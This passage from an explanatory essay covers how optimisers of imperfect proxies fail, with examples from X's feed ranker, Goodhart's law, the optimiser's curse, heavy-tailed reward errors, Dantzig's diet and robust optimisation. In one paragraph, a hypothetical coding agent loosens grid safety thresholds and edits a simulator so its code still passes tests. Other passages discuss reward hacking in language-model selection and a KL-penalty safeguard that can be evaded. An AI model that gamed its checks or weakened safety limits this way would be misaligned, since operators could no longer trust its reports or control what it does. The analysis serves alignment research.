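| Supplied model | Fitted by engineers from plant tests | Corrected maps and driving times | Learned from users' behaviour |
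| Supplied objective | Targets and penalties | Costs and penalties | Weights, often revised |
| Limited horizon | Long enough for its moves to take effect | One day | One reaction to one post |
| No model of itself or its operators | Yes | Yes | Predicts users, but not X's staff |

X's ranker is still narrow in most respects. It can't write a post, and it doesn't choose how much weight to give each kind of engagement. It is less narrow than the other two systems mainly because its model is learned rather than written by hand, and because that model predicts the behaviour of the people the ranker acts on, rather than temperatures, as in a refinery controller.

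This makes a short horizon harder to judge. For the leaking tank, an engineer could compare a one-minute plan with an infinite one and calculate how little the shorter plan lost. Nobody can do the same calculation for a feed, because nobody has an equation for how a year of recommendations changes a person. The ranker's data also come from reactions to posts that its earlier versions showed, so it has the least data on the kinds of posts they rarely showed.

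Users can also object to posts by blocking, muting, reporting or pressing "not interested". The ranker predicts these reactions and subtracts points for them, which is a useful safeguard that a refinery controller lacks. But the score rises whenever predicted objections fall, whether because the posts have improved or because the user has stopped bothering to object. A greedy ranker can't plan to wear users down, since it counts only their reaction to the current post. A ranker that optimised over months might have an incentive to, if its model were good enough.

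The people who write posts also respond to the ranker. Unlike valves, they can read the controller's published settings and change their behaviour to get a bigger audience. Once replies earn points, they have a reason to write posts that solicit replies. In November 2026, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says the ranker ignores predicted replies to posts with the reply label. Mick found that most of this system was switched on by early December, but couldn't confirm that posts were losing their points because the last switch was missing from the public code.

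## Mathematical models of maximising an imperfect measure

People who beg for replies on X exploit a gap between what the ranker rewards and what the company wants. Every proxy leaves such a gap. Mathematical models can show when a maximiser makes the gap worse and when it does no harm.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal.

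| Kind | What happens | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest score also picks the luckiest error | A refinery tests ten catalysts once each and buys the top scorer, which was partly lucky |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches extremes where the old relationship fails | Extra heat always raised a furnace's yield, but at still higher temperatures the product breaks down |
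| Causal | Intervening changes how the proxy relates to the goal | A power company builds so many windmills in a windy valley that they slow the wind |
| Adversarial | People with other goals respond to the proxy | Packers who earn a bonus per box start splitting orders into smaller boxes |

The windmills are Manheim and Garrabrant's own example. Several kinds of failure often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to fix, because ordinary statistics can correct for it. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation is strong enough.

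Regressional failure is the mildest kind. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. Options with higher scores are still better on average, but by less than the difference in their scores.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a refinery is considering several new catalysts, and all of them are really worth exactly as much as the present one. Call that value 0. The refinery tests each catalyst once, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the refinery will buy the catalyst with the highest one. If Φ(x) is the chance that a single estimate falls below x, the chance that all n of them do is Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest estimate, whose mean is

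∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve. The integral comes to 0.85 for three catalysts, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. With ten catalysts, the refinery will expect an improvement of 1.54 and get nothing.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the problem. The curse persists even when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) later found an error in their original simulation that had understated the curse. When the true values of three options are spaced 1 apart, the buyer picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, but the chosen option still falls short of its estimated value by 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 first reported.

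The optimiser's curse affects the forecast more than the choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) and compares the curse to the winner's curse, in which the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. Buying the catalyst with the best result is still sensible if all the tests were equally reliable, but it is a mistake to budget for 1.54.

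The Bayesian correction pulls each estimate towards what the buyer would have expected without the test. If true values vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and the test errors have variance σ², the best guess is

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − μ).

The fraction is the signal variance divided by the total variance. If the signal and noise variances are both 1, the buyer should halve the estimate's distance from the mean. In the example where every catalyst is worth 0, the true values don't vary, so τ² is 0 and the formula correctly gives 0.

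When some tests are noisier than others, the correction can also change the decision. Suppose τ² is 1 and μ is 0. One catalyst scores 2 in a rough test with an error variance of 3, so its corrected value is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Another scores 1.2 in a careful test with an error variance of 0.5, so its corrected value is 1.2 × 1/1.5 = 0.8, and the refinery should buy this one. The method needs a reasonable estimate of how much true values vary, which a company may have for catalysts but not for something it has never tried.

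A solver may compare billions of plans, but most of them rely on the same sales forecast and prices, so their errors rise and fall together. The optimiser's curse therefore inflates the best plan's estimated profit much less than it would inflate the best of a billion independent estimates.

### Attributes that the proxy omits

Shrinking the estimates doesn't help if the proxy leaves out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case by describing the world with L attributes, where people want more of every one. A constraint limits the possible combinations, and increasing any attribute uses up some of what the constraint allows. The machine's proxy rewards increases in only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and omits the rest.

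Their example is a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the attributes' squares can't exceed 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

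| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the recommender does what its designers hoped, because it takes resources from things the community has plenty of. True utility peaks when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy can rise another 41 per cent after that, but by the end of that rise the feed has no diversity or well-being left and is worse than when it started.

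Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the measure ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a better score.

This result alone doesn't guarantee a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which the losses can be arbitrarily large. The first is that, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a bounded set. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, usually because of diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower limit. The theorem also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the machine optimises it completely.

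Without diminishing returns, the damage can disappear. If utility is a + b and the constraint is a + b ≤ 10, a machine that maximises a alone will end with a = 10 and b = 0. Utility is still 10 because giving up each unit of b allows one more unit of a.

The condition about floors matters in industry because engineers can raise a floor by adding a constraint, though only for attributes they thought to protect. For example, a refinery controller's objective has no term for furnace life, but a temperature limit stops the controller from wearing out the furnace to increase output.

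### The remedies they prove

One remedy is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute that the proxy omits, so that every gain in a correctly weighted proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the designers would need to protect a large set of attributes that they may not be able to list.

The other approach is to let people revise the proxy or switch the machine off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine could destroy a vast amount of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before anyone reacted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it lowers an attribute the proxy omits only as far as its gains require. They also use a measure called sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources that increase uses.

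If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, small efficient steps are guaranteed to improve true utility. In the recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy. At the peak all four have a sensitivity of 0.1. Past the peak, the designers should switch to rewarding diversity and well-being. The guarantee holds only if the machine changes the world slowly relative to how often people revise the proxy, and doesn't interfere with their revisions.

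Combining the remedies works even better. If each new proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds everything else fixed, the process converges to the best possible state. The proof assumes that utility has diminishing returns and that the constraint is convex, much the same conditions that make optimisation easy for a solver.

A proxy can include every attribute and still fail by weighing them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studied this case after Neth, reviewing the earlier theorem, objected that it covered only proxies with missing attributes. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant with an objective that increases with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some such objectives are highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and satisfies nobody. An AI that maximises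 such an objective still ends at a point where no attribute could rise without another falling, so its worst possible outcome is the worst of these efficient compromises.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose a machine gives each option a score S = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. An option with an extremely high score might be very good, or its error might be very large. Which is more likely depends on how quickly extreme values of V and X become rare (the tails of their distributions).

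Suppose an option has a score of 10, which is the sum of its true value V and an independent error X. If V and X both follow a standard bell curve, V = 5, X = 5 is about 72 billion times as likely as V = 0, X = 10, so a high score is good evidence of a good option. If V still follows that curve but the probability density of a large error falls only as 1/x³, large errors are much more common, and V = 0, X = 10 is about 34,000 times as likely as V = 5, X = 5. In that case, the option is probably an average one with a very large error.

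*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. Demanding ever higher scores raises the average true value without limit if the error is independent of the true value and has a light enough tail, and if there is no upper limit on how good an option can be. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value returns to what it was before any selection as the required score rises. The paper calls this catastrophic, although the average ends up no worse than it would be without optimisation.

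Their paper also casts doubt on a popular safeguard, a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted system. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose an outcome with a score of a million happens once in a billion times under the trusted system and once in a thousand under the new machine. The average score rises by about 1,000, but the divergence is only about 0.013, less than a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two random options. When scores have heavy tails, a machine can get a very high average score while behaving normally almost all the time.

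The severity of this problem depends on the search method. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that picking the best of n random options avoids the severe version for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. A machine that searches this way needs a large n to get an extreme score, and a large n also produces a large divergence.

Picking the best of n can still end up achieving nothing. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out what happens as n grows if true values have an upper limit.

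| Error | True value of the chosen option as n grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Eventually returns to the average |
| Bell curve, with the widest spread for bad options | Can end below a random choice |

The last row is the only one in which optimising does worse than not optimising, and this can happen without heavy tails. If the scores of bad options vary more than those of good options, bad options will supply most of the extreme scores. In one of Gui and colleagues' failing simulations the proxy had a rank accuracy of 83 per cent, so doing well on ordinary comparisons does not prevent a proxy from failing when it is optimised.

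*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates how large the search can get before bad options take over. If good and bad options have average scores μ_g and μ_b, and spreads σ_g and σ_b, the highest bad score catches up with the highest good one at about

n = exp[(μ_g − μ_b)² / 2(σ_b − σ_g)²].

Suppose good plans score 1 point more than bad plans on average, but the scores of bad plans are more spread out. If their spread is larger by 0.25, bad plans catch up after about 3,000 plans. If it is larger by 0.2, they catch up after about 270,000. A small error in measuring the spreads can therefore greatly change how many plans it is safe to search.

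### When the error depends on the goal

Most of these results assume that the error has nothing to do with the true value. That is doubtful for a feed, where anger may hold people's attention precisely because the material is bad for them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal among options that score above a high threshold m is about

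m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They prove that the goal keeps rising with the score if the goal varies more than the error. They call this case benign because the goal still improves, even though its correlation with the score gradually disappears among the top options. Otherwise, raising the score can lower the goal even when the goal and the error both follow bell curves. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is zero, each extra point of score raises the goal by 0.2 points on average. If their covariance is −1.5, each extra point lowers it by 0.25.

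They also construct a case in which the goal falls to its minimum. The error is heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mostly where the goal is low. A lighter tail makes the decline faster. Doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 when the error's tail shrinks as 1/x³, and by 16 when it shrinks as 1/x⁵. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had associated the strong form of the law with thick tails, but this example shows that tail thickness alone doesn't determine whether the strong form occurs.

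### How far the search reaches

Errors in a proxy's highest scores matter more when a search examines more options. Suppose a proxy is wrong only about the highest-scoring millionth of options. If a machine examines 1,000 random options, Gui and colleagues' bound implies that the errors can change the expected result by at most 0.1 per cent of the difference between the best and worst outcomes. If it examines 10 million, it will almost certainly choose an option that the proxy is wrong about.

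Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 options and found that some heavy-tailed errors did no visible damage, although they provably would in a large enough search. They conclude that no finite sample of options can show that a proxy is reliable in searches larger than the sample. On real answers from language models, they found few such failures, all in programming tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the scoring models they tested mostly had light tails. Neither result rules out failures in a larger search.

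A refinery controller is fairly safe in this respect because it chooses among valve settings within limits engineers already know. This protection depends on the first mark of a narrow maximiser, its fixed list of options. A system that invents its own options can reach parts of the distribution that nobody has sampled.

### Does maximising a proxy always end badly?

Optimising an imperfect measure does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount. It still ranks the options perfectly, so no amount of optimisation does harm. Khalaf and colleagues' *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rise and then a fall in true reward as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods. But according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*,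 their analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

Cross and colleagues prove a result that sounds much more pessimistic. If the possible states form a continuum, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test of how closely it matches human values, unless the test requires a perfect match. To build such a proxy, they copy the true values and add a very thin spike in value at the worst possible state. In a finite world, one wrong value can be enough. Twenty railway switches have about a million combined settings, and a controller's proxy could score all of them correctly except one that causes a crash, which it scores highest. They acknowledge that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The spike is a strange function, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well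 aligned.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that disaster is the normal result when a very capable system maximises a fixed objective over outcomes. In its hypothetical example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and loses points for power cuts. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An agent that acted at random would be harmless because it couldn't do any of this.

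Their theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's values that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. D is how far the safety threshold is above what the agent would achieve by maximising something irrelevant. If every particular outcome is almost always unattainable, p is tiny and the requirement is huge.

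The amount of information the proxy needs depends on the numbers. If the best possible outcome is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5 and the result of maximising something irrelevant is worth about 0.01, then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. An agent that has learned that people hate power cuts in hospitals could surely guess how they feel about power cuts in schools, so the theorem is weaker evidence about real systems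 than Marklund and colleagues suggest.

They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information about people's values a proxy may contain, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than an agent that knows nothing. The proof doesn't show how to find that amount. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which choose at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of actions instead of taking the best one. If a harmful action would come up by chance once in a million, a quantiliser takes it at most once in 10,000, while a maximiser takes it every time if it has the highest score.

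The pessimistic theorems also assume a fixed proxy, whereas industrial proxies usually change, as X's weights have. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires people to revise the proxy according to what they really value. If a company keeps whichever weights produce more engagement in an A/B test, its revisions optimise engagement too, and a decline in well-being won't prompt anyone to change the weights.

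## Calculations and case reports: how controllers and planning models fail

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947 and tested it on a problem from the economist George Stigler, who had looked for the cheapest diet, chosen from 77 foods, that would meet nine nutritional requirements. Stigler knew no method for finding the optimum, but by clever trial and error he found a diet costing $39.93 a year. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that nine clerks with desk calculators used the simplex method to find the true minimum, $39.69, in a combined total of about 120 working days.

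Stigler had left taste out of the model on purpose. Conversable Economist quotes his warning that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dieticians' low-cost diets allowed for taste and variety, and cost two or three times as much. Dantzig later found less obvious omissions by using a diet model on himself.

### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. He wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day, and his proxy for fullness was the weight of the food minus its water. He fed data on more than 500 foods into a computer at the RAND Corporation and asked his wife Anne to cook whatever it recommended. Most of each menu was plausible, but each one included something she couldn't serve.

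| The menu called for | What was wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons of vinegar | The data gave vinegar no water | Dantzig struck vinegar off the list |
| 200 bouillon cubes a day | Nothing limited salt | He allowed at most three cubes |
| Two pounds of bran a day | Dry weight was a poor proxy for fullness, and nothing limited bran | He limited bran |
| Two pounds of molasses a day | The same proxy, and nothing limited molasses | Anne took over |

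The vinegar resulted from a model error. Vinegar is mostly water, but Dantzig's source listed it as a weak acid with no water content, so the model counted 500 gallons as nearly two tonnes of solid food. Correcting that one number would have solved the problem.

The bouillon cubes exposed a missing constraint, because the official nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt. Salt has weight but no water or calories, so it was an ideal food by Dantzig's formula. He tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. His doctor told him there was no limit on salt because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then set a limit of three cubes, which he describes as the first upper bound on a variable in linear programming.

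Dry weight may be a fair proxy for fullness among ordinary meals, but it fails at two pounds of bran, which makes this an extremal Goodhart failure. Dantzig limited bran but left the formula unchanged, so the program replaced the bran with molasses, the next food that scored well. With hundreds of foods on the list, he could have spent weeks adding limits. Anne instead took the good ideas from the menus and planned a diet herself, and he lost 22 pounds on it.

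Dantzig published the story about forty years later, and some quantities may be exaggerated. For example, two pounds of molasses contain more than 2,000 calories, which would have exceeded his own limit. But the three kinds of mistake are believable, and they need different repairs even though they looked the same on the menu.

### Optimal control with no guaranteed margin

Anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is too much, but a controller's settings are just numbers, so mistakes in them can be much harder to spot. The best-known example is LQG control, which combines the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) with a Kalman filter.

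An LQR that acts continuously and measures the whole state stays stable even if the actuator, such as a valve or motor, is only half as strong as the model assumes, or any amount stronger. (The tank controller went unstable with a valve four times too strong because it acted only once a minute.) In 1978 John Doyle showed that this guarantee disappears completely when the controller relies on a filter's estimate of the state.

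Doyle's example has two quantities that change according to

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,

where u is the control action and w is a random disturbance. Left alone, both quantities grow without limit. The instruments measure only x₁, with some noise, so the filter has to work out x₂ by simulating the system, including the effects of the controller's own actions. If the actuator is stronger than the model assumes, the simulation drifts away from the truth, and the controller responds to a state the system isn't in.

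Let q be the penalty for being off target and σ the strength of the disturbance. Define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df).

Since f and d are always greater than 4, no choice of q and σ lets the controller tolerate an actuator more than 6.25 per cent too strong. A similar condition puts the limit for a weak actuator at 12.5 per cent, though the actual tolerance is smaller. When q and σ are both 1, the system goes unstable if the actuator is 5.6 per cent too strong or 7.9 per cent too weak. Raising σ to a trillion reduces the tolerance for a strong actuator to about 0.00002 per cent. Engineers had often raised q or σ because they believed this made a controller less sensitive to such errors.

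A PID controller tuned by a standard rule does far better on the same system. The table gives the actuator strengths each controller tolerates, as multiples of the strength in the model. The penalty q is 1 wherever it applies.

| Controller | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| LQG, Doyle's disturbance, σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| LQR, whole state measured | 0.47 | No limit |
| PID | 0.33 | No limit |
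| LQG, disturbance in x₂ only, σ = 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| LQG, disturbance in x₂ only, σ = a trillion | 0.47 | 167 |

However, the PID controller tolerates less delay than the first LQG controller, about 0.08 time units compared with 0.13.

The last row shows the usual reply to Doyle. His example is odd because the same disturbance affects both quantities at once. If the engineer models the disturbance as entering only through x₂, where the control action also enters, and greatly exaggerates its strength, the filter relies more on measurements and less on its simulation. The controller then regains almost all of the LQR's tolerance. Doyle himself suggested adding fictitious noise. Because this remedy gives the filter a false description of the disturbance, the resulting controller is no longer optimal for the real one.

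Doyle's calculation for one small system shows that optimality in the model doesn't guarantee robustness, so engineers have to check every design. It doesn't show that installed LQG controllers often fail. The same lack of a guarantee affects MPC, because many proofs of its stability assume that instruments measure the whole state and don't cover a controller that relies on an estimate.

### Plans with no slack

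Planning models can be fragile in a similar way. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, examined 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard public collection. They treated simple numbers, such as 1 or 0.25, as exact, and numbers such as 8.598819 as estimates. When they changed the estimates at random by up to 0.01 per cent, the original optimal plan in 13 of the 90 programs broke at least one constraint by more than 50 per cent of the required amount.

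Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, examine one of these programs in detail. PILOT4 has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, one of which requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal plan, this sum consists of one positive term of about 104,958 and several negative terms that add up to about 104,935. The difference is exactly the 23.4 required. If the coefficients in the negative terms are wrong by 0.1 per cent, their total can be wrong by about 105, which is 4.5 times the whole requirement. The plan can therefore miss the requirement by 450 per cent. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, print the size of the error as 0.01 per cent, but the coefficients give 450 per cent only at 0.1.)

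That is the worst case, in which every error pushes the same way. With random errors of up to 0.1 per cent, the plan still broke the constraint half the time, by 125 per cent on average. One would expect a plan that meets a constraint exactly to break it half the time, because any error in the wrong direction is enough. Optimal plans often have no slack in their most important constraints, because slack usually costs money.

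According to MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, part of the manual for a commercial solver, a manager who learns the true numbers sometimes has to change the whole plan because a slight adjustment is impossible.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski chose the errors themselves, so their test doesn't show that anyone lost money by following these plans. But few companies know their costs and yields to within 0.01 per cent. A solver's correct proof that a plan is optimal can therefore be very weak evidence that the plan will work.

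### Portfolios built on estimates

Investors have to work with far less accurate numbers than these. The economist Harry Markowitz proposed choosing the shares w of each investment in a portfolio to maximise

wᵀμ − (γ/2)wᵀΣw,

where μ lists the expected returns, Σ contains their variances and covariances, and γ expresses how much the investor dislikes risk. Computing the answer is easy because the problem is convex, but μ and Σ have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is past returns.

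Suppose two funds each have a true expected return of 5 per cent a year above that of a savings account. Each has a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.9. The best portfolio divides the money equally. An investor who estimates the returns at 6 and 4 per cent, and scales the formula's answer so that the shares add up to 100 per cent, will put 240 per cent of the money into the first fund. The investor raises the extra 140 per cent by selling borrowed shares of the second fund, which is called short selling. The true expected return is still 5 per cent, but the standard deviation rises from 19.5 to 25.9 per cent. With ten years of data, the estimated gap between the two returns is typically wrong by nearly 3 percentage points, so an error of 2 points is ordinary. As with the optimiser's curse, the formula gives too much weight to whichever fund the investor has overestimated.

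The 1/N rule divides an investor's money equally among N assets and needs no estimates. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared it with 14 models, including Markowitz's and several designed to reduce the effect of estimation errors. The comparison used seven datasets and judged each model on returns that it had not used for its estimates. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N. In simulations based on the US stock market, the optimising models needed about 3,000 months of data (250 years) to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

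*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with about twenty more years of data. The table shows some of its monthly Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above a safe investment by the standard deviation of that excess return. The optimised portfolios used estimates from the previous ten years, except in the hindsight column.

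| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised | Optimised, no short selling | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Three US factor portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| US shares grouped by size and value | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| The same groups plus extra factors | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

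Markowitz's formula lost to equal shares in the first four datasets and won in the last two. On industry data, it would have done very well with perfect knowledge of the period's average returns and risks, but with estimates it did much worse than equal shares. No strategy tested significantly beat equal shares in every dataset, although more strategies won in some datasets than in the original study.

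Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the inputs. DeMiguel and colleagues took their expected returns from the previous five or ten years, which can give absurd forecasts. *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* relays the example of February 2009, when the average return on large US stocks over the previous five years was −5.66 per cent, and nobody who expected that to continue would have held stocks. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when the expected returns came from longer histories, or even when they were invented but plausible. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, likewise conclude that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising.

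*The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* also cites a 2018 paper by Hsu and colleagues, which attributes most reports of methods beating 1/N to data snooping, meaning that researchers tried many methods on the same data and reported the ones that worked. The figure of 500 years depends on the assumptions of one simulation, so it shouldn't be treated as a general law. Both sides of the debate accept that the result depends on the quality of the estimates, but they still disagree about how good an investor's estimates can be.

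### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a bound, such as Dantzig's limit of three bouillon cubes or a ban on short selling, but a bound can exclude good choices as well as mistakes. Gelmini and Uberti found that the ban improved the performance of Markowitz's formula in the four datasets where the formula had done worse than 1/N. In the other two, the ban reduced the formula's gain, in one case cutting the Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.22.

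Penalising large moves makes a controller gentler without forbidding any of them. In the one-valve tank, the penalty raised the cost by almost a quarter when the model was correct.

**Robust optimisation** builds the possible errors into the problem. The planner specifies an **uncertainty set**, the collection of data values that might be true, and looks for the plan with the best worst case among those that meet every constraint for all these values. Suppose a constraint requires Σ aᵢxᵢ ≥ b, and each coefficient aᵢ could be wrong by up to δᵢ. The robust version is

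Σ aᵢxᵢ − Σ δᵢ|xᵢ| ≥ b.

The second sum is a safety margin that grows with the quantities in the plan. It rules out the PILOT4 plan, which relied on two very large numbers almost cancelling.

This protection can require very little loss of performance. Ben-Tal and colleagues reported that guarding against errors of 0.1 per cent worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent for every NETLIB program. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed a framework of bars to be as stiff as possible under one main load. A stray load 1 per cent as large, in an unexpected place, made the optimal design deform 17 times as much as under the main load. The robust design was only 0.24 per cent less stiff under the main load, and stray loads hardly affected it.

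A robust design sacrifices more performance in their antenna example. The antenna combines 40 rings and should respond with a strength of about 1 to signals from one range of directions and as weakly as possible to others. In the optimal design, the unwanted response was at most 0.018. In a simulation with realistic random errors of up to 0.1 per cent in the ring settings, it rose to between 97 and 536, which makes the antenna useless. The robust design gave 0.065 without errors, 3.6 times the optimum, but stayed below 0.066 with the same errors, thousands of times better than the optimal design. A more cautious version, which allowed for all 40 errors being as harmful as possible at the same time, gave 0.110.

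Robustness can also be expensive when items can't be split. The best load for the 10-kilogram van was two 5-kilogram parcels, together worth £14. If either parcel could weigh 1 per cent more than its labelled weight, a robust planner can't take both, and the best remaining load is the single £9 parcel, which brings in 36 per cent less revenue.

Making an optimisation problem robust can also make it harder to solve. A robust linear program usually stays tractable, but some convex quadratic problems become NP-hard even with a simple uncertainty set, and engineers then have to use a cautious approximation.

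A more basic limit is that somebody has to choose the uncertainty set. If the true values lie outside it, the method's guarantee no longer holds (Stanford, *Lecture 18*, 2025). Allowing for 1 per cent errors in every number in Dantzig's food table would not have helped with the vinegar, because 1 per cent of zero is zero. It would not have helped with the bouillon cubes either, because the problem there was a missing constraint, and robust optimisation only protects constraints already in the model.

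Only a person could fill that gap for Dantzig. Anne knew that nobody should eat two pounds of bran, though no one had thought to write it down. Overrides like this take the person's time, and the person may reject an unfamiliar plan that would have worked. They also reduce the optimiser to a source of suggestions, which is how Anne used the menus in the end.

### How people found the mistakes

The false entry for vinegar mattered because the program compared hundreds of foods and selected the one whose error made it look best. It would not have harmed somebody who planned meals by habit. Markowitz's formula likewise selects overestimated funds. In PILOT4 and Doyle's example, the optimum depends so closely on the model's exact numbers that almost any inaccuracy can ruin it, even one that doesn't make an option look better. In both situations, optimising more thoroughly makes the quality of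 the model more important.

People caught the worst mistakes because they could see them in time. Dantzig read out the menu before supper, and the worst result of his experiments was a mouthful of brine. UPS found the faults in ORION's early routes by following them in a car before using the system across its fleet. Mathematicians could test PILOT4 and the LQG controller by changing one number at a time and calculating the effect, without running a plant or a business on the result.

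A bad portfolio is harder to recognise because its returns look much like bad luck. Economists with decades of data still disagree about whether optimising helps. Case reports must also miss the failures that nobody noticed. The published cases are therefore good evidence about how optimisers go wrong, but they probably exaggerate how often people catch the failures.

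## Field experiments: what engagement ranking does to users

Harm from a feed is hard to spot because a post that wastes somebody's time looks much like any other post, whereas Anne Dantzig could see that two pounds of bran was too much for dinner. Researchers therefore run field experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a real feed and compare the results. They also ask people whether they wanted the posts they got.

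### Why people click on posts they don't want

A company that ranks posts by engagement assumes that people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a **revealed preference** and one that a person reports a **stated preference**. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the difference with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away.

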